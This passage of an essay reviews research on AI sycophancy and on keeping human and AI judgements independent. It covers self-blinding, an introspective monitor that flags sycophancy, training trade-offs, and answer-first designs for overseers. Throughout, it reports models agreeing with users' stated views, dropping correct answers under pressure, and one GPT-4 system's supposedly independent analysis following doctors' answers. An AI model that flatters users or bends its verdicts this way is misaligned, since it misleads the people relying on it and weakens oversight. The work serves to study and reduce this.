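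Replies to questions scored close to zero. Among the other versions, replies to plain statements scored lowest and replies to convictions highest. The low score for questions isn't surprising, because a reply can hardly agree too much with an unstated opinion. A second test is more informative because it compared ways of handling the same opinionated messages. The reductions in this table come from the published coefficients.

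| What happened to the opinionated message | Odds of a higher sycophancy score fell by a factor of |
|---|---|
| One model rewrote it as a question, and another saw only the question | 5.4 |
| The answering model rewrote it as a question, then replied | 2.6 |
| The answering model had an instruction to reply "without being sycophantic" | 1.9 |

The first method probably works best because the answering model never receives the opinion. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" reduced the odds by a factor of only 1.3. The test can't show whether the replies became more accurate, because the questions had no right answers, and it covered only single-exchange conversations. A question can also reveal the user's view. A doctor who asks whether a patient has pneumonia reveals that she suspects it, and she would reveal less by listing the findings and asking for the most likely diagnoses.

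Telling the AI to disregard the user's opinion may not make its judgement independent. *SWAY* (2026) found that a plain instruction against sycophancy could backfire. It made a Llama model agree with users more, and it made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus disagree with them more. An AI biased towards disagreeing with the user still depends on her view, so its objections are weaker evidence. A prompt that took the models through counterfactual reasoning brought measured sycophancy close to zero in most cases.

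Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared such instructions with actual blindness. They wrote 60 disputes, for example between roommates who disagree about when to wash up. Every prompt contained both sides' full accounts, and only their order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. Swapping the labels moved GPT-4.1's verdict by an average of 9.3 in log-odds, roughly the distance from 100:1 against a party to 100:1 in favour. A small Qwen model's verdict moved by 16.1.

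None of the instructions the researchers tried made either model neutral. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 with every instruction. GPT-4.1 still favoured the user when told to ignore which side was hers, or to answer as if it didn't know. When told not to be sycophantic, it favoured her opponent by 5.9.

In self-blinding, the model instead consults a fresh copy of itself that has never seen the biasing information. The copy saw the people labelled only as "Person D" and "Person Q", and the original model read the copy's verdict before giving its own. This brought the original model's verdicts much closer to those of a blind model, but some sycophancy remained. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't, compared with 94% and 89% for Qwen. A user who wants the blind answer is better off reading the copy's reply directly.

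The method requires an extra model call and adds some delay, and someone has to remove the right details. Christian and Mazor did this by hand for the main test because models that could consult a copy on their own rarely did so in these disputes, and often gave the copy too little information when they did.

The copy of the question without the user's view has to go in a separate conversation. In a related experiment on race and gender, Christian and Mazor put a redacted version of a case in the same conversation as the original and told the model to consider only the redacted text. With this instruction, GPT-4.1's answers were further from those it gave when shown only the redacted version than they were with no instruction.

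A clinical trial seems to have had the same problem. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) built a version of GPT-4 that was supposed to analyse a case independently and then compare its conclusions with the doctor's. But doctors who had answered first pasted the case and their answers into the chat together. The transcripts suggested that the AI's "independent" analysis had followed what the doctors wrote, even though it had been explicitly told to complete that analysis first. Sending the case alone and saving the reply before sharing the doctor's answers would have enforced that order.

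When a user's opinion runs through a long conversation, she can't easily remove it. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a monitor that could help. The researchers gave the model Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, which answers questions about how the model behaves as an assistant. To test for sycophancy, they asked the observer whether the assistant's verdict on a moral dilemma would have changed if the user hadn't shared an opinion. They checked its answers by also giving the assistant each dilemma without the opinion.

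Across five evaluations, including one for sycophancy, the observer ranked a randomly chosen problem case above a randomly chosen harmless one 91% of the time on average, compared with 83% for an outside model that read the transcript and 78% for asking the assistant directly. Sycophancy was one of the two evaluations on which the observer gained most. Access to the assistant's own weights seems to matter, because two larger models trained on the same data scored only 68% and 65%.

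The monitor would probably perform worse in everyday use, because half the sycophancy cases in its test were positive and the researchers left out the ambiguous ones. In the constructed audit of 1,000 items, the exposed AI agreed with the user on 885, and 185 of those agreements appeared only after it had seen her view. A monitor that caught 80% of the 185 and wrongly flagged 20% of the other 700 would raise 288 flags, of which 148 would be correct. When a user can remove her opinion, asking again without it is more reliable than using the monitor, and the researchers obtained their answer key this way.

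### The information that blinding discards

The main objection to blinding is that the user's view may contain real information. A doctor may suspect a diagnosis because of how the patient walked into the room. If she leaves out both the suspicion and the observation, the AI judges the case from a less complete description.

The user can avoid much of this loss by telling the AI what she observed but not what she concluded. She can still combine her conclusion with the AI's blind answer afterwards. The separation is imperfect, because a user who describes only the observations that fit her conclusion reveals it anyway.

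Training a model to resist its users may discard more of the useful information they provide. In an early success for this approach, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) fine-tuned Google's PaLM models on artificial examples, which made them repeat users' opinions less often. But a model that never changes its answer, even when the user offers good evidence, would also pass this kind of test.

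In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often four small open models gave up a right answer when the user insisted on a wrong one, and how often they corrected a wrong answer after reading real evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, training Llama 3.1 8B to withstand pressure lowered the first rate by 33 percentage points but also lowered the second by about 50. Training on both goals together was better, but it still failed to improve both rates in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

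More recent models show a similar pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models exam questions along with a suggestion from either the user or a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. Half the suggestions corrected a mistake the model would otherwise have made, and half were wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% vs 78%), but it also adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion much less often (27% vs 98%). Prompts that warned models only about deferring to the user also made them less responsive to the other sources. Choosing an AI for its low sycophancy score could therefore mean choosing one that ignores good evidence.

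A user can get an independent opinion from an AI and still have it consider her reasons by asking twice. She first gives it the facts without her conclusion and saves the reply, which serves as the second opinion. Then she adds her view and her reasons and asks again. She should treat this later reply as a discussion of her argument, and change her mind only for reasons she can check. If the AI now agrees with her because she mentioned a test result it hadn't known about, the change may be an improvement. If it agrees but cites nothing new, she should rely on its first reply.

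She needs to save the first reply because the model may change its answer in the second for no good reason. Before any extra training, Ma and colleagues' four models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their right answers when the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether they were sure. Experts may need to be especially careful. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested models on false medical claims over several turns, and the odds of a sycophantic answer were 2.6 times as high for a user described as a physician as for a layperson.

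Giving the AI evidence as a document also helps. The models Ma and colleagues tested corrected 54% to 64% of their mistakes when the evidence came as a reference note, but only 40% to 56% when the user presented the same text as her own thought. The full two-answer procedure is still mainly a proposal. Everett and colleagues' trial came close to testing it, but the AI had the doctor's answers from the start.

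### Recording the person's answer first

An overseer can also be kept blind to the AI's answer until she has given her own. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested this as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", designs meant to make people think before they rely on an AI. The second design showed people the AI's suggestion only if they asked for it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds to see it. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. The simulated AI was right on three-quarters of the meals.

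| Share of right choices | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs recovered less than half of the corrections people lost by seeing the AI's suggestion, and the three designs didn't differ significantly from each other. They also made people somewhat less accurate where the AI was right. If the AI were wrong on only 5% of meals, the same rates would give an overall accuracy of 69% with the ordinary display and 65% with the forcing designs. A manager who looked only at average accuracy would drop the forcing designs, even though they more than triple the correction rate.

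Professionals can rely too much on their own first answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays of dogs with an AI's help. Some saw its findings at once and others had to record provisional findings first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their findings when it disagreed. Answering first took no extra time. But the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its findings at once did marginally better.

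Doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial were more willing to revise than the radiologists. Among those who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted the AI. This may be partly because their AI wrote a commentary comparing its view with theirs, while the radiologists saw only a verdict and a confidence figure for each finding. Overall scores were 82% for doctors who answered first and 85% for those who saw the AI first, a difference that could easily be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored about 9 points higher. The AI alone had the highest average score, so these doctors had more to gain by following it than by checking it.

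Having the overseer answer before she sees the AI's opinion preserves a record of her independent judgement, but it doesn't make her final judgement independent. In the earlier example, an overseer who adopted the AI's opinion half the time caught 7 of its errors instead of 14. An organisation that keeps only her final answers loses the other 7 corrections, but if it also keeps her first answers, it can send all 38 original disagreements to a third person. The referral should probably be automatic, because the radiologists who answered first were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

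The record could also change an organisation's incentives. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, imagine a hospital that uses AI to read scans. In their invented figures, better diagnoses raise the hospital's expected benefit from 0.18 to 0.40. But the hospital incurs an extra penalty when a review finds that the AI led a doctor to miss a cancer she would have caught alone. Reviews find 80% of these cases but only 1% of those in which the AI helped her find a cancer. The expected benefit therefore falls to 0.15, and the hospital is better off without the AI. If first answers were on file and the hospital checked every case in which the doctor changed her mind, the same figures would give an expected benefit of 0.535, because the hospital would find all the harmful changes and also all the helpful ones, which are somewhat more common in these figures.

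Delaying access to the AI also helps on longer tasks, if people have enough time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with more time wrote better essays when they worked alone before using a language model. Those who had the model at the start or throughout tended to do worse, apparently because its first suggestions shaped which documents and ideas they pursued.

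An overseer who can't produce her own answer can at least read the source before the AI's account of it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people an AI summary and customer reviews of the same products. The summary had more influence on people who read it first, while the reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. Participants often underestimated how much the summary had affected them. Before opening code or a long plan, an overseer could write down the tests it must pass, though this suggestion doesn't come from the experiments.

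Users may dislike these methods. The veterinary radiologists who answered first found the AI less useful, and Buçinca and colleagues' participants found the forcing designs more complex. People also tend to rate replies that agree with them more highly, as Cheng and colleagues found in personal disputes. A developer that competes for users therefore has a reason to show the answer at once and make it agreeable. An employer that pays people to check an AI has more reason to use these methods despite complaints, because it suffers the consequences of the errors its checkers miss.

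### Changing the evidence or the adviser

Having the user and the AI each answer before seeing the other's answer doesn't help when both have read the same flawed data. The user could instead give the AI different documents, such as a second study of the same question. In theory this should help, just as a friend who has heard a separate weather forecast adds more than one who has heard the same forecast as you. For human–AI pairs, this seems to be an untested proposal.

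To add information, the documents have to contain new evidence. Dividing the existing evidence between the user and the AI makes their agreement more meaningful but doesn't tell them anything more. In Kong and colleagues' cue model, a person with a capability of 1 who reads a whole file is right 76% of the time. If she and the AI each read half, each is right 69% of the time, and the best combination of their views is right 76% of the time. Dividing the file protects a user who would otherwise count the same evidence twice, but it also means that neither reader can notice if the other misreads a page.

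Shared background is harder to change. Tests on models have found that the developer's name is a poor guide to whether two models share errors, so choosing an AI from another developer may not make its advice more independent. An organisation should instead compare each candidate AI's past errors with those of the people it will work with.

An organisation choosing a second AI to check the first shouldn't give up too much accuracy for independence. Suppose the first AI is wrong on 20 claims in 100. One candidate for the second is equally accurate, but its errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the first AI's. The other candidate's errors are independent of the first AI's, but it is right on only 66 claims in 100.

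| Of 100 claims | Accurate, correlated checker | Weaker, independent checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors it contradicts (of 20) | 10 | 13 |
| Right answers it contradicts (of 80) | 10 | 27 |

The weaker checker is the better choice only if missed errors are very harmful and someone has time to investigate 40 objections instead of about 20. It wouldn't help the reviewer make a simple yes/no decision, because she is right 70% of the time on her own and should never change her answer to match its advice.

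Adding a second adviser while keeping the first avoids this choice, but the new adviser may adjust its advice to the first one's. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) analyses an adviser who can predict the advice a person's own AI will give and wants to offset it. If the right figure is 100 and the AI will give 120, the adviser gives 80, so that someone who averages the two gets 100, but someone who never consults the AI is left with 80.

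In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting experiment with 69 people, a simple version of this policy reduced the average error but didn't eliminate it, partly because participants kept about a third of the weight on their own first estimate, which the policy had ignored. The method can improve a decision, but the adviser's figure is no longer an independent opinion. A person who saw 80 and 120 might conclude that the question was very uncertain, even though the adviser had deliberately created most of the disagreement.

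A developer could also use complementary training, which penalises an AI's errors more heavily on items that people tend to get wrong, instead of treating every error alike as ordinary training does. The table compares the independent AI from the reviewer's example with an invented AI trained this way.

| Of 100 claims | Ordinary AI | Complementary AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 49 |
| Reviewer right, AI wrong | 14 | 21 |
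| Reviewer wrong, AI right | 24 | 28 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 2 |
| AI's accuracy | 80% | 77% |
| Chance that she is right if they agree | 90% | 96% |
| Correction rate | 70% | 91% |

The complementary AI is less accurate alone but better for her in either role, provided that someone can settle the disputes, which rise from 38 to 49. If she always deferred to it, she would be right 77% of the time, compared with 80% for the ordinary AI. To beat 80%, she has to settle at least 32 of the 49 disputes correctly.

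For general-purpose language models, this kind of training seems to be mostly a proposal. Byun and Wilder got a similar effect on one task just by asking for contrarian reasoning. Training would need a large set of items with human answers and trustworthy outcomes, and the AI would learn which mistakes the people who supplied those answers tend to make. A model trained on what online workers miss might be little help to a specialist, who makes different mistakes.
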